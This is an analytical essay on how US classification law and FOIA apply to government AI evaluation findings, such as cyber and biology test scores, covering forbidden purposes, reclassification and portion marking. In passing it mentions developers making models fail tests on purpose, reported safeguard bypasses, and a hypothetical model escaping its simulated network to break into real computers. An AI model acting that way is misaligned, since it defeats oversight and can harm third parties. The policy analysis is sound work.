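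Scores go out of date quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, describes a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate measured length by the time a human would need, required 80% reliability and capped the computing a model could use on each task. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, and the two newest models then exceeded both trends. Agencies must review their classification guides at least once every five years, which is much too slow for a guide that fixes a secret threshold score, because models that anyone can download might exceed that score by the second year.

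### The rule on significant doubt

Under section 1.1(b) of the order, an official who has significant doubt about the need to classify information must leave it unclassified. This rule should matter a lot for AI findings, because the evidence behind them is often limited. A report may be based on ten attempts at one simulated network, or on a study of volunteers who used last year's models.

However, an official can be unsure whether disclosure would cause harm without doubting the need for secrecy. The official may have no idea whether anyone would use a working attack on unpatched hospital software and still be sure that publishing it would be reckless. The rule has the most effect when the official cannot tell whether disclosure would give attackers anything they don't already have.

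Nobody can sue to enforce the doubt rule. Under the same section, the rule does not change the criteria for classification or create any right "subject to judicial review", and a general clause at the end of the order rules out any enforceable right against the government. A company therefore could not win a case by showing that a reasonable official would have had more doubt. A FOIA requester can still argue that the classification failed to meet the order's criteria, including the one on damage. The rule is mainly useful inside the government, where staff with access to a finding can cite it when they dispute a marking.

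### Basic research

Section 1.7(b) forbids officials to classify "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". A better statistical method for estimating the difficulty of test questions would normally be protected, even if CAISI later used it to score hacking tests. A study of how to exploit browser flaws may also be basic research, but a government lawyer would argue that it is clearly related to national security. On that reading, section 1.7(b) would not protect the study, and an official could classify it if it met all four ordinary conditions.

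University researchers have a stronger basis for resisting restrictions in National Security Decision Directive 189, President Reagan's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The administration feared that the Soviet Union and its allies were collecting American research for military use. But a National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson had found that universities and open scientific communication were only a minor source of the technology the Soviets obtained. Reagan's policy was to leave the products of federally funded fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security required control, agencies had to use classification. They had to decide whether it was appropriate before awarding a grant or contract, and to review their grants and contracts periodically. They could not restrict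 unclassified research or its publication unless a statute allowed it.

Suppose CAISI pays a university for an unclassified study of how much AI models help novices. Under the directive, officials cannot later tell the researchers to withhold the results because they are awkward. They have to classify the results through the normal procedure, cite a statute that restricts publication, or let the university publish.

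The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. That definition excludes proprietary research and product development, so the directive offers little help to a company that tests its own model. It is less clear whether the definition covers CAISI's tests of commercial products. They resemble product testing, but until the summer of 2026 CAISI ordinarily published many of the results.

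Reagan's policy has lasted. *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*, a page from the Association of American Universities, reproduces a Defense Department memorandum that applies the policy to research under contract. An early critical article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, argued that the directive and its cover memorandum left the administration a loophole. The directive's exception for statutes is wide enough to allow export controls, and a president can withdraw the directive altogether.

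### Helping attackers choose a model

One argument for secrecy is that criminals could use government scores to find the best model for hacking without testing each one themselves. This argument is most convincing for models that anyone can download, because nothing prevents a criminal who reads the scores from using the model. Yet CAISI published its scores for two such models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

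If a developer restricts access to a model, knowing the model's score is much less useful to an attacker than having access to it. The government seems to have recognised this in June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign persons. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, officials acted after reportedly learning that users could bypass the models' safeguards. The department had lifted its controls on Fable, the public version, by the end of the month. An official would have a better case for hiding a method of bypassing safeguards than for hiding a score, because the method gives an attacker access.

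Much information of this kind is also already public. AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* in April 2026, while Anthropic was restricting access to the model. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network that AISI and CAISI later used to test Kimi K3. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not finish "Cooling Tower", a second simulation involving industrial equipment.

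AISI updated these results in May after testing a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten. A secret American score for either model would probably add little to these results.

AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, because the simulated networks AISI uses are undefended. It plans to test models against defended networks. Disclosing a secret finding that a model regularly got past a particular security product would tell attackers something new, but the product's maker and customers would need to know it just as much.

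Publication also helps defenders who will never see a classified report. AISI's results came with advice to install security updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep logs. Executive Order 14409 includes rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get better access to cybersecurity tools, and few of them employ anyone with a security clearance. Publication also helps businesses choose a model, as Senator Budd argued in his letter about CAISI's work on DeepSeek. The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that open findings help later researchers and the organisations that build benchmarks.

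An attacker's own skill partly determines how much he gains from choosing the best model. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) tested this for AISI at the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI tools and half without. Most of the gains from AI in completing a whole attack were statistically insignificant. On the easiest of three attacks, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical skills. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI.

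These results suggest that telling an unskilled criminal which model to use would not, by itself, have made him a capable hacker in 2025. They are less reassuring about 2026, because the participants used models older than Mythos Preview, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half of those with AI access encountered refusals. AISI's simulations, by contrast, measured what a model does largely on its own, where a person's lack of skill may matter less.

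### Revealing what the government can detect

Hickok (2026) sets out this case for secrecy in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, although she opposes the order as a whole. If the government published its cyber benchmark, foreign adversaries could work out which attacks it can and cannot detect. An attacker who knew that the NSA's tests never covered a certain type of equipment might target that equipment. This damage is easy to describe, and category (g) fits it well.

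The argument that disclosure would reveal secret methods is much stronger for a test's contents than for its results. A score on a public benchmark reveals nothing about secret methods, because everyone can already read the questions. Even a score from a secret test may reveal very little. For example, CAISI's published estimate of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag did not expose the contents of the private tests behind it. An official who wants to classify such a score has to show how a reader could work out the method from the number.

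The argument does even less to justify hiding how a review program works. In a *SCOOP* report on the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409, Mitchell (2026) quoted Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". According to Mitchell, defenders of the framework's secrecy cited national security and the fact that the document was still evolving. The second reason is unrelated to damage to national security, since an unfinished document can be harmless.

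Hickok objects that secrecy withholds information from a wide group, including smaller AI companies, academic researchers and many of the cybersecurity staff who protect essential services. They cannot find out what the threshold is, how the government set it or whether companies are treated alike. These drawbacks do not rule out classification when disclosure would do real damage, since the order has no rule that useful information must stay public. But they matter when an official is in doubt or is choosing how much to classify.

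### Teaching developers to pass the test

A developer who knew the questions in advance could train a model on them, and the score would be a poor measure of what the model can do. A developer who wanted to avoid review could instead make the model fail. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's approach, argues that the classified process can provide a threshold that developers cannot game, as long as it also covers models that companies use only internally. The institute wants the government to build similar benchmarks for biological weapons and other dangers once models become capable enough.

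Keeping test questions private is good practice in measurement, and AISI does it without claiming that every question is a state secret. To classify the questions under the 2009 order, an official must also explain how disclosing them would damage national security. The official could argue that a developer would use the questions to game the test, so the government would fail to recognise a dangerous model and lose the chance to protect its networks before release. That is a plausible account of damage to national defense, but each step needs support. The last step is weaker than it looks because the framework is voluntary, and a company that wants to escape review can decline to join.

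Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists notes that developers cannot examine the classified benchmarks or check that the government applies them consistently. An error could delay a harmless model, which would hurt its developer without improving security. An error could also let a dangerous model through, and the secrecy would then have helped damage national security. The Federation's proposal to use outside assessors with clearances would reduce this risk without making the questions public. Officials could also publish the general method and a few retired questions while keeping the current test secret.

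### What published biology results show

The damage from disclosing biological findings is harder to judge because a model's success on written tasks does not guarantee success in a laboratory. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an experiment in which people without expertise wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those with access to leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. AISI also found that models beat biologists with doctorates by up to 60% on open-ended questions.

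AI developers publish comparable results in system cards, which describe their tests of a new model. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes another exercise on paper, in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic reported that those using the model scored about 2.5 times as high as a control group.

A large laboratory trial produced different results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little laboratory experience, 77 of whom were randomly given access to leading AI models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

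Only four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. With nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and other measures suggested there was one. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. With AI, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made people worse, to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, although both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

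An official could not use the 4.7 figure alone to show that AI lets novices make a virus, because the participants only had to write a protocol. A critic of secrecy could not use the laboratory trial to show that current models are harmless either, since it tested models from mid-2025. Even if a newer government trial found a much larger effect, the official would still have to explain how disclosing it would help someone build a weapon, because AISI and others have published such numbers for years.

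The details are a better candidate for classification. A finding that a model reliably gets novices past a particular obstacle, with a transcript that shows how, could save a would-be attacker months of failed attempts. AISI makes a similar distinction. It publishes overall results so that governments, companies and the public have evidence about AI, and withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

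### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

American officials faced a similar choice about two scientific papers on H5N1 bird flu. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a form of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual substitute for people in flu research. The US National Institutes of Health had helped fund the work, which was unclassified.

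That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government passed this on to the authors and editors as non-binding advice. Officials hoped to share the missing details with scientists and health agencies that needed them, but had no working system for deciding who qualified. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

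The board looked at revised versions in late March and changed its advice. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. It now judged that the papers would not immediately enable dangerous misuse, and that knowing the mutations could help health agencies watch for a threatening strain in nature. Fouchier had also clarified that his virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air. Kawaoka's paper appeared in *Nature* in May and Fouchier's in *Science* in June, after the Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence.

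The board considered much the same question about added harm as arises under the 2009 order, although it was not applying that order. Its members were experts who had read both papers, yet they reversed themselves within about three months, after the researchers clarified their results and other scientists argued for the benefits. An NSA official who classifies an AI finding alone may never hear from the people who could correct a mistaken estimate of the damage.

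Partial publication may still work better for AI than it did for bird flu. Health agencies wanted to look for the same mutations that a malicious scientist might copy, so removing them from the papers would have removed much of the benefit. With AI, a hospital deciding whether to buy a model or speed up its security updates can use a cyber score without seeing the exploit, which only the software's maintainers need. Biological findings are closer to the flu papers, because both the people designing a model's safeguards and someone trying to make a weapon would need to know which steps the model helps with.

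## The purposes for which classification is forbidden

An official with the authority to classify a finding, and a believable account of the damage its disclosure would do, may still be acting for a reason the law rules out. Section 1.7(a) of Obama's 2009 order contains four such reasons. "In no case" may officials classify information, keep it classified or fail to declassify it in order to:

1. hide a breach of the law, inefficiency or an administrative mistake;
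2. spare a person, an organisation or an agency embarrassment;
3. "restrain competition"; or
4. block or postpone the release of information that does not need protecting for the sake of national security.

These bans apply only to classification. If officials halted CAISI's publications in June 2026 to prevent embarrassment, section 1.7(a) did not forbid it unless they also classified the reports.

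### How the wording developed

The ban dates back at least to March 1972, when President Nixon issued *Executive Order 11652*. The order forbade officials to classify information to hide inefficiency or administrative error, to save a person or department from embarrassment, to hold back competition or "independent initiative", or to keep information secret "for any other reason" when it did not need protection. The phrase "for any other reason" suggests that the last item began as a catch-all for motives the drafters had not thought to name.

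President Carter changed the list most. The White House's *Executive Order 12065* (1978) added concealing violations of law, and extended the ban on preventing embarrassment to cover any "organization". That leaves little doubt that the ban covers a company whose AI model does badly in a government test. Carter dropped "independent initiative", which Nixon's order had not defined. He also moved the catch-all to a separate provision and made it cover delaying the release of information as well as refusing it. In *Statement on Issuing Executive Order 12065 Concerning National Security Information*, Carter (1978) said officials should use classification "never to cover up mistakes or improper activities".

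President Reagan's order, the White House's *National Security Information* (1982), allowed more secrecy than its predecessor. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure* records criticism that the order reversed a 30-year trend towards narrower classification. But it kept every forbidden purpose and put them back into one sentence. President Clinton's order, reproduced in the Justice Department's *Executive Order 12,958* (1995), turned that sentence into the numbered list still in use. George W. Bush left the list unchanged when he amended Clinton's order through Executive Order 13292, as the White House's *Executive Order 12958* (2003) shows.

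Until 2009 the ban covered only the act of classifying. An official who had classified a finding for good reasons, and later kept it secret to protect a colleague, could argue that the ban did not apply. Obama then extended the ban to keeping information classified and failing to declassify it. This extension may matter more for AI findings than the original ban, because they can lose their sensitivity within months.

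### Motive and need

The bans on hiding errors, preventing embarrassment and restraining competition depend on why the official acted, while the ban on delaying release depends mainly on whether the finding needs protection. An official may delay the release of a finding that needs protection, but a good motive does not justify delaying one that doesn't. A reviewer can therefore apply the ban on delay by reading the finding and asking what harm its disclosure would do, without working out what the official was thinking.

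This makes the ban on delay the easiest to use, but also partly redundant, because a harmless finding already fails the damage condition in section 1.1(a). The ban also makes clear that officials may not hold back a harmless finding even for six weeks, so they cannot justify a delay by saying the public will get the finding eventually.

Motive is much harder to establish. Officials seldom write down that they want to avoid embarrassment, and several people may have shaped the decision to classify. An analyst who marks a report according to a classification guide may have no motive except to follow it. In that case, a reviewer has to ask why someone wrote the guide that way.

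An official may also have several reasons for classifying information. The order does not define "in order to", so it is unclear whether an improper purpose must be the only purpose, the main one or just one of several. A sensible test is whether the official would have classified the same information if it had made everyone look good. "In no case" could be read more strictly, as forbidding classification with even a partly improper aim. But then an official with something to hide could not classify a working attack on a power station, and it is unlikely that any president intended this.

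The law clearly forbids classifying a finding that is embarrassing but harmless. For example, an agency might learn that a scoring error in its expensive new hacking test ranked an obsolete model above a current one. If the agency has corrected the error, an attacker gains nothing from hearing about it, so no official may classify the finding, and a reviewer does not need to prove a bad motive. In practice, however, outsiders may never find out that the record exists.

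A finding can be both dangerous and embarrassing. Suppose a model defeats the login system on an agency's own network, which the agency should have replaced two years earlier. An official may classify the method until the agency replaces the system, even if he is also glad to avoid bad press. Now suppose his emails show that he published similar flaws in other agencies' systems and classified this one only because it was in his own agency's system. He has broken the rule, but publishing the method would still be reckless. An official with no stake in the matter should probably make a fresh decision about the method, while the agency releases whatever shows only its neglect. The new decision would not excuse the first official, who could still face sanctions.

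Obama's addition applies when a finding is no longer dangerous. Suppose that in March an agency classifies a transcript containing a working attack on hospital software, the manufacturer releases a fix in May, and the hospitals finish installing it by September. By October, the transcript mainly shows that the agency took seven weeks to warn the manufacturer. Officials may not keep it secret to hide that delay. They should still check that the danger has passed, since some organisations install fixes late and the same technique may work on similar software.

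The ban on keeping information classified "in order to" hide something doesn't cover simple neglect, such as forgetting a transcript. But Clinton's order required agencies to declassify information as soon as it stopped meeting the standards for classification, and Obama's order keeps the requirement. That rule applies whatever the reason for the delay.

### Applying the bans to AI findings

All the agencies, companies and results in the following cases are hypothetical.

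In a hypothetical case, an agency tests a model in April and reports no serious biological risk, and the company releases the model in May. In July, a better test shows that the model gets novices past a difficult laboratory step. The transcript of the July test may deserve protection, but an official may not hide an administrative error by classifying the fact that the April test missed the capability. The agency could fairly reply that an honest scientific miss is not an administrative error. The miss would still embarrass the agency, however, so the ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment would apply. The agency could argue more strongly that admitting the miss would show adversaries what the government cannot detect. That argument works only while the agency still relies on the April test and has not corrected the weakness.

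In another evaluation, a model leaves its simulated network and breaks into a real company's computers. The staff realise they had no legal authority to allow this. An official may classify the technique if disclosing it would cause damage, but may not classify the incident to conceal a violation of law. The order does not limit this ban to violations by the government, so the ban would also apply to classifying information to protect an AI company that had broken the law.

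In a third case, the government has chosen a company's model to protect hospital networks, and a new test shows that the model helps with almost every harmful request. The agency may not classify the result to protect the company's reputation or the official who chose the model. Classifying it could also restrain competition, because hospitals would not learn that a rival's model had done better. The agency could still publish the failure rate and try to classify the exact prompts that get round the safeguards, since an attacker could use them.

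To classify a bad score for a leading American AI company, the government would need to describe some harm to national defense or foreign relations beyond lost sales. A government lawyer might argue that the score itself damages national security because American leadership in AI is a national-security interest, and the order does allow officials to classify some economic information. But this argument would let them hide almost any bad news about a large technology company, which is hard to reconcile with the order's ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment to an organisation.

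Publishing only the results of a favoured company's rivals is harder to detect. Suppose an agency tests six models, publishes four poor results and classifies two equally poor results for companies close to the administration. Each decision might look reasonable on its own, so a reviewer has to compare all six. But the agency may have innocent reasons for treating models differently. One model may be free to download while another is still months from release, or a company may have agreed to testing only on condition of confidentiality.

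No public document shows an official classifying an assessment of an American model. CAISI's best-known assessments concern Chinese models, but that may be because its agreements with American companies did not provide for public reports.

The date on which classification ends can reveal an attempt to delay release. Suppose an agency discovers on October 1 that a company's safeguards fail, and the company plans to sell shares to the public on October 15. An official classifies the finding until October 16. If the company is going to repair the safeguards on the 16th, there is a security reason for choosing that date, at least for the details of the failure. If nothing relevant to security happens that day, the official will struggle to explain the choice. The same goes for a report that an official classifies until the day after Congress votes on a bill to make testing compulsory. Ordinary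 checking before publication doesn't require classification, even when it takes weeks.

### The accident report in *United States v. Reynolds*

In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia, during a flight to test secret electronic equipment. Nine of the 13 people on board died, including three civilian engineers, whose widows sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to give it to them or even show it to the judge. Its chief lawyer, Major General Reginald Harmon, swore that releasing it would seriously hamper "national security, flying safety and the development of highly technical and secret military equipment".

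Because of the refusal, the trial judge treated the government's negligence as established and awarded the widows $225,000. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court reversed the judgment six to three without seeing the report. It accepted that there was a reasonable danger the report would mention the secret equipment. The widows then settled for $170,000.

*Reynolds* is the leading case on the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence in a lawsuit. It illustrates how hard it is to judge motive when nobody outside the agency can read the document, though it did not test a ban on classifying for improper purposes. The privilege is still in use. Justice Breyer, writing for the Supreme Court in 2022, applied *Reynolds* in a case about a suspected CIA prison in Poland.

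The Air Force declassified the report in 1996, according to the ABA Journal. Judith Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, learned about the declassified records on the internet in 2000 and ordered them (Aldisert 2005, *Herring v. United States*). She and other relatives concluded that the Air Force had lied. In their petition to the Supreme Court, they claimed that the reports contained "nothing approaching" a military secret (Los Angeles Times 2004). They also argued that the records revealed only the Air Force's fault (Inside the Air Force 2003). The records mentioned "secret electronic gear" but gave no details, according to an article by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. An earlier article by the Committee attributes the crash to errors by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew.

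The government read the same report differently. The Justice Department's brief in *Herring v. United States* relied on a district judge's finding that the report described an "electronics project" needing an aircraft that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or higher. The report also explained what the Air Force required to fix the bomber's engine trouble. The judge thought such details could have harmed national security in the wrong hands, and that officials at the time were better placed to judge the danger than people looking back fifty years later.

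The court of appeals also ruled against the families, but on a narrower ground. Aldisert, writing for the court, held that the Air Force's claim could reasonably cover the workings of the B-29 as well as the secret equipment. The families therefore could not show that Air Force officials had committed perjury, let alone the "egregious misconduct" needed to reopen such an old case. He noted that the report named the electronics squadron and described the kind of aircraft its project needed, but he did not decide whether this revealed secrets about the mission. The decision established that the families had failed to prove fraud, but not that the Air Force needed to keep the whole report secret.

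Each side was probably right about part of the report. A few details may have interested a Soviet spy in 1950, but much of the account of the Air Force's mistakes would not have. Even the Justice Department said it knew of no indication that engine fires on B-29s had been classified. Harmon had also argued that witnesses would speak less openly to investigators if their statements became public. An AI agency could make the same argument about an inquiry into why its testers missed a dangerous capability. This may be a good reason for confidentiality, but to classify the inquiry, an official would still have to explain how releasing it could damage national security.

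The case has made some judges more suspicious. Law & Crime reported that Justice Neil Gorsuch referred to it in his dissent from the 2022 decision, when he warned that officials may use national security to hide "ordinary negligence".

### Signs of protection and signs of concealment

A reviewer who cannot read an official's mind can look at how the official handled the finding.

| What to check | Suggests protection | Suggests concealment |
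|---|---|---|
| Description of damage | Someone wrote down who could misuse the finding, and how, when classifying it | A vague explanation appears only after a complaint |
| Good and bad results | The same rule covers both | The agency publishes flattering scores and classifies the rest |
| End of secrecy | The date or event has a security reason, such as a software repair | The date follows a vote or a share sale, or nobody can explain it |
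| Public summary | The agency publishes the main result, including its own mistakes | There is no summary, or it leaves out the mistake |
| Timing of the decision | The decision came before anyone asked for the finding | The decision followed a journalist's question or a FOIA request |

Equal treatment of good and bad results is probably the most useful sign of the official's motive, because it comes closest to showing what the official would have done with a more flattering finding. The best evidence would be a classification guide approved before the tests began. If the guide lists scores on public benchmarks as unclassified, the agency committed to that treatment before knowing whom the scores would embarrass. A reviewer should still check whether early results were circulating when the guide was written.

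A missing release date does not by itself show that an official classified information for a forbidden purpose. The order requires a date, but the omission may be carelessness, and information stays classified when an official has set a level but left out other markings. A late decision to classify can also be innocent, since staff may not notice a working exploit in an old file until someone asks for the file. Nor does a public summary rule out a forbidden purpose, because an official who wants to hide a mistake can publish an accurate score and omit the mistake.

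Outsiders can usually see which results an agency has published and whether it has issued summaries. They are much less likely to see the description of damage or the exact date of the decision, so they should ask for both.

### Making published findings secret again

Presidents have changed the rules on whether the government may reclassify information it has already released, and the rules for classifying a record after someone has requested it.

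| Order | Information already declassified and released | A record that someone has requested |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 12065 (Carter, 1978) | Officials may not reclassify it | For new records, the agency head or deputy must authorise classification |
| Executive Order 12356 (Reagan, 1982) | Senior officials may reclassify it if it needs protection and they can reasonably recover it | The official in charge of the agency's classification program, or anyone with original Top Secret authority, may also classify it |
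| Executive Order 12958 (Clinton, 1995) | Officials may not reclassify it | The agency head, the deputy or the official in charge of the program must take part or direct the work |
| Executive Order 12958 as amended (Bush, 2003) | The agency head or deputy may reclassify it if this is necessary for national security and the agency can reasonably recover it | Same rule as in 1995 |
| Executive Order 13526 (Obama, 2009) | Only the agency head may approve reclassification, under stricter conditions | Same officials, with some further situations covered |

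Under section 1.7(c) of Obama's order, the agency head must personally approve each reclassification in writing, after the agency decides, document by document, that it is needed to prevent "significant and demonstrable damage" to national security. The agency must also be able to recover the information "without bringing undue attention" to it, and must promptly report the reclassification to the National Security Advisor and the director of the Information Security Oversight Office. Extra steps apply to records that the National Archives has already opened to the public.

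The condition about recovery should protect the reports CAISI has already published. Schroeder, a Justice Department lawyer, explained Reagan's weaker version of the rule in *An Overview of Executive Order 12356* (1982). He was thinking of cases such as a mistaken release to a single FOIA requester, and thought it obvious that the government could not recover information it had released to the general public. Anyone could download CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped write the report on Kimi K3, presumably has its own copy of that report. An attempt by the Secretary of Commerce to collect every copy would also draw far more attention to the reports than they have had so far.

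The order's wording leaves a gap, however. Section 1.7(c) covers information that an agency declassified and then released, and CAISI's reports were apparently never classified. Section 1.7(d), on records that someone has requested, covers only information that the government has not properly disclosed before. A government lawyer might therefore argue that neither rule protects a published report of this kind, and that an official could classify it under the ordinary conditions. That reading would give information that was once secret more protection from classification than information that was always open, which makes little sense. The official would also have to explain what new damage could come from disclosing a report that the government had put on its own website.

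The reports of July 2026 came out while the reported halt should still have been in force. The government could also argue that CAISI's staff published them against instructions, in which case the release might not count as one "under proper authority". Nothing public suggests that they did, and CAISI updated the Kimi K3 report in August, which would be odd if publishing it had been a mistake.

The Commerce Department can take the reports off its website without classifying them, much as the announcement of the testing agreements disappeared in May. This would make the reports harder to find, but people with copies could keep sharing them.

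Section 1.7(d) matters more for the unpublished transcripts and logs behind CAISI's reports. If someone files a FOIA request for the GLM-5.2 transcripts, the department may still classify them, provided that they meet the order's ordinary conditions and that the Secretary, the deputy secretary or the official in charge of the department's classification program takes part in the work or directs it. The department must classify document by document, so it could not classify "all evaluation logs" in a single decision. An evaluation can produce thousands of transcripts, and the order does not settle whether a file containing a thousand of them is one document.

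Section 1.7(d) allows a record to be classified after someone has requested it. A transcript with a working exploit may have been left unclassified by oversight, and it would be foolish to release it just because someone asked. But a senior official has to take responsibility for the decision, which makes it harder for a junior employee to classify an embarrassing record and hope that the requester gives up. The section does not apply if an official had properly classified the record before the request arrived, so a requester has reason to ask when the decision was made. The answer could matter for the records in the lawsuit over the White House's AI framework.

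Obama also applied these requirements to information that has reached its set date or event for declassification. If an official classified an attack until the manufacturer released a repair, the attack is declassified automatically when the repair comes out. To classify it again, an agency has to go through the same senior officials, one document at a time, even if nobody has asked to see it.

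## Separating the secret parts of an evaluation report from the rest

An evaluation report usually contains both information that officials may classify, such as a working exploit, and information that no one may classify, such as the date testing began. Obama's order requires staff to mark each part of a report separately and, where they can, to move the secrets into an addendum, so that the exploit doesn't make the date secret. FOIA then requires the agency to release whatever it can reasonably separate from the secrets. But one rule lets officials classify individually harmless items together when the combination reveals a secret.

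### Marking each portion

Under section 1.6(c) of Obama's order, the agency that writes a classified document must show which portions are classified and at what level, and which are unclassified. A portion is ordinarily a paragraph, but the implementing rule, Part 2001 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, also counts titles, tables, charts and bullet points (§ 2001.21(c)). Staff put a symbol in front of each portion: (TS) for Top Secret, (S) for Secret, (C) for Confidential or (U) for unclassified. Derivative classifiers must do the same under § 2001.22(g).

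Under § 2001.21(b), the cover marking gives the highest classification level of any portion, so a 60-page report with one Secret paragraph has "SECRET" on its cover. To learn whether a particular finding is secret, readers have to look at the symbol beside it.

The Information Security Oversight Office accepts in its booklet of worked examples, *Marking Classified National Security Information* (2010), that nobody can mark every cell of a spreadsheet. It says staff should mark at least the title and the heading of any row or column that contains classified information. If they mark no rows or columns, readers have to assume that everything in the spreadsheet is classified at the document's overall level. In a report marked Secret, an analyst who didn't mark the rows or columns in a table of scores could therefore lead readers to treat even the names of the tested models as Secret.

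Transcripts are harder to separate because one run can fill thousands of lines and the regulations do not explain how to divide a log. For databases, § 2001.23(e) requires a system that cannot determine the correct marking for search results to display the highest classification level of anything in the database, with a warning that the results may include unclassified material. Staff may not base derivative classification on such results. A Secret banner on a printout from an evaluation database may therefore reflect the level set for the whole database rather than the contents of the printout.

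Some documents may lawfully omit these symbols. Drafts and other working papers need only a date and an overall marking until staff keep them for more than 180 days, file them permanently or send them outside the office that wrote them (§ 2001.24(d)). An agency can also ask ISOO to waive portion marking for a category of information. Administrative burden is not ordinarily enough to justify a waiver, and every waiver must have an expiry date (§ 2001.24(k)).

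According to ISOO, staff must portion mark even unclassified documents that they keep on a classified system. If CAISI writes up an unclassified score on such a system, the report should have a (U) beside each paragraph, which makes it much easier to move the report off the system later.

### Putting the secrets in an addendum

Beyond the marking requirements, section 1.6(g) of the order covers documents that are mostly unclassified. If classified information is a small part of such a document, the official must put it in a classified addendum "whenever practicable", or else prepare a version that can circulate at the lowest possible classification level. Section 2.1(c) gives derivative classifiers the same duty, so it applies even to an analyst who is only following a classification guide.

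The phrase "whenever practicable" leaves agencies room for excuses, but few apply to an AI evaluation. Evaluators already tend to write a summary of scores and methods and keep the transcripts separately. An agency makes separation difficult for itself if it includes a working exploit in its description of the test.

This duty matters because Executive Order 14409 directs departments to share their assessments with developers and researchers. A researcher without a security clearance could read the main report but not the addendum. If staff send the two together, § 2001.24(b) requires the covering document to state that it is unclassified once someone removes the enclosure.

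The order does not require the agency to publish the main report, so an official can write an entirely unclassified account of a test, as section 1.6(g) recommends, and never release it.

### FOIA's duty to release the remainder

Outsiders can use FOIA to seek the parts of an evaluation report that are not secret. Under 5 U.S.C. § 552(b), an agency must give a requester any "reasonably segregable portion" of a record after deleting the exempt parts. Ordinarily, it must also show how much it deleted and under which exemption.

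Classification markings such as (U) and (S) do not determine what an agency must release under FOIA. An agency may withhold a paragraph marked (U) if another exemption covers it, and it may have to release most of a paragraph marked (S) if the only secret in it is a product's name. FOIA requires an agency to release only what it can "reasonably" separate from the secret material, so the agency may withhold a whole passage if deleting the secrets would leave only fragments.

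Judges sometimes check an agency's deletions for themselves. *Exemption 1*, a guide for requesters from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, describes a case in which a court read records the FBI had withheld and found that the bureau had improperly blacked out unclassified information about a public seminar. In another case, a court ordered an agency to divide videos into manageable parts and give a reason for withholding each one. The agency's descriptions were so confused that the judge decided to examine the videos privately.

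A transcript is much like a long video. If an agency claims that it cannot separate any part of a 9,000-line transcript, it should expect to explain why it cannot release the first 3,000 lines, in which the model reads the instructions and lists the files on a simulated computer. The agency may have a good reason, such as that the instructions come from a secret test, but it has to state that reason.

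### When harmless items become secret together

Section 1.7(e) lets an official classify a compilation of individually unclassified items only if the combination reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the order's standards for classification and that the individual items do not otherwise reveal. The order joins these two conditions with "and", but the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press joins them with "or", which makes the rule look much broader than it is.

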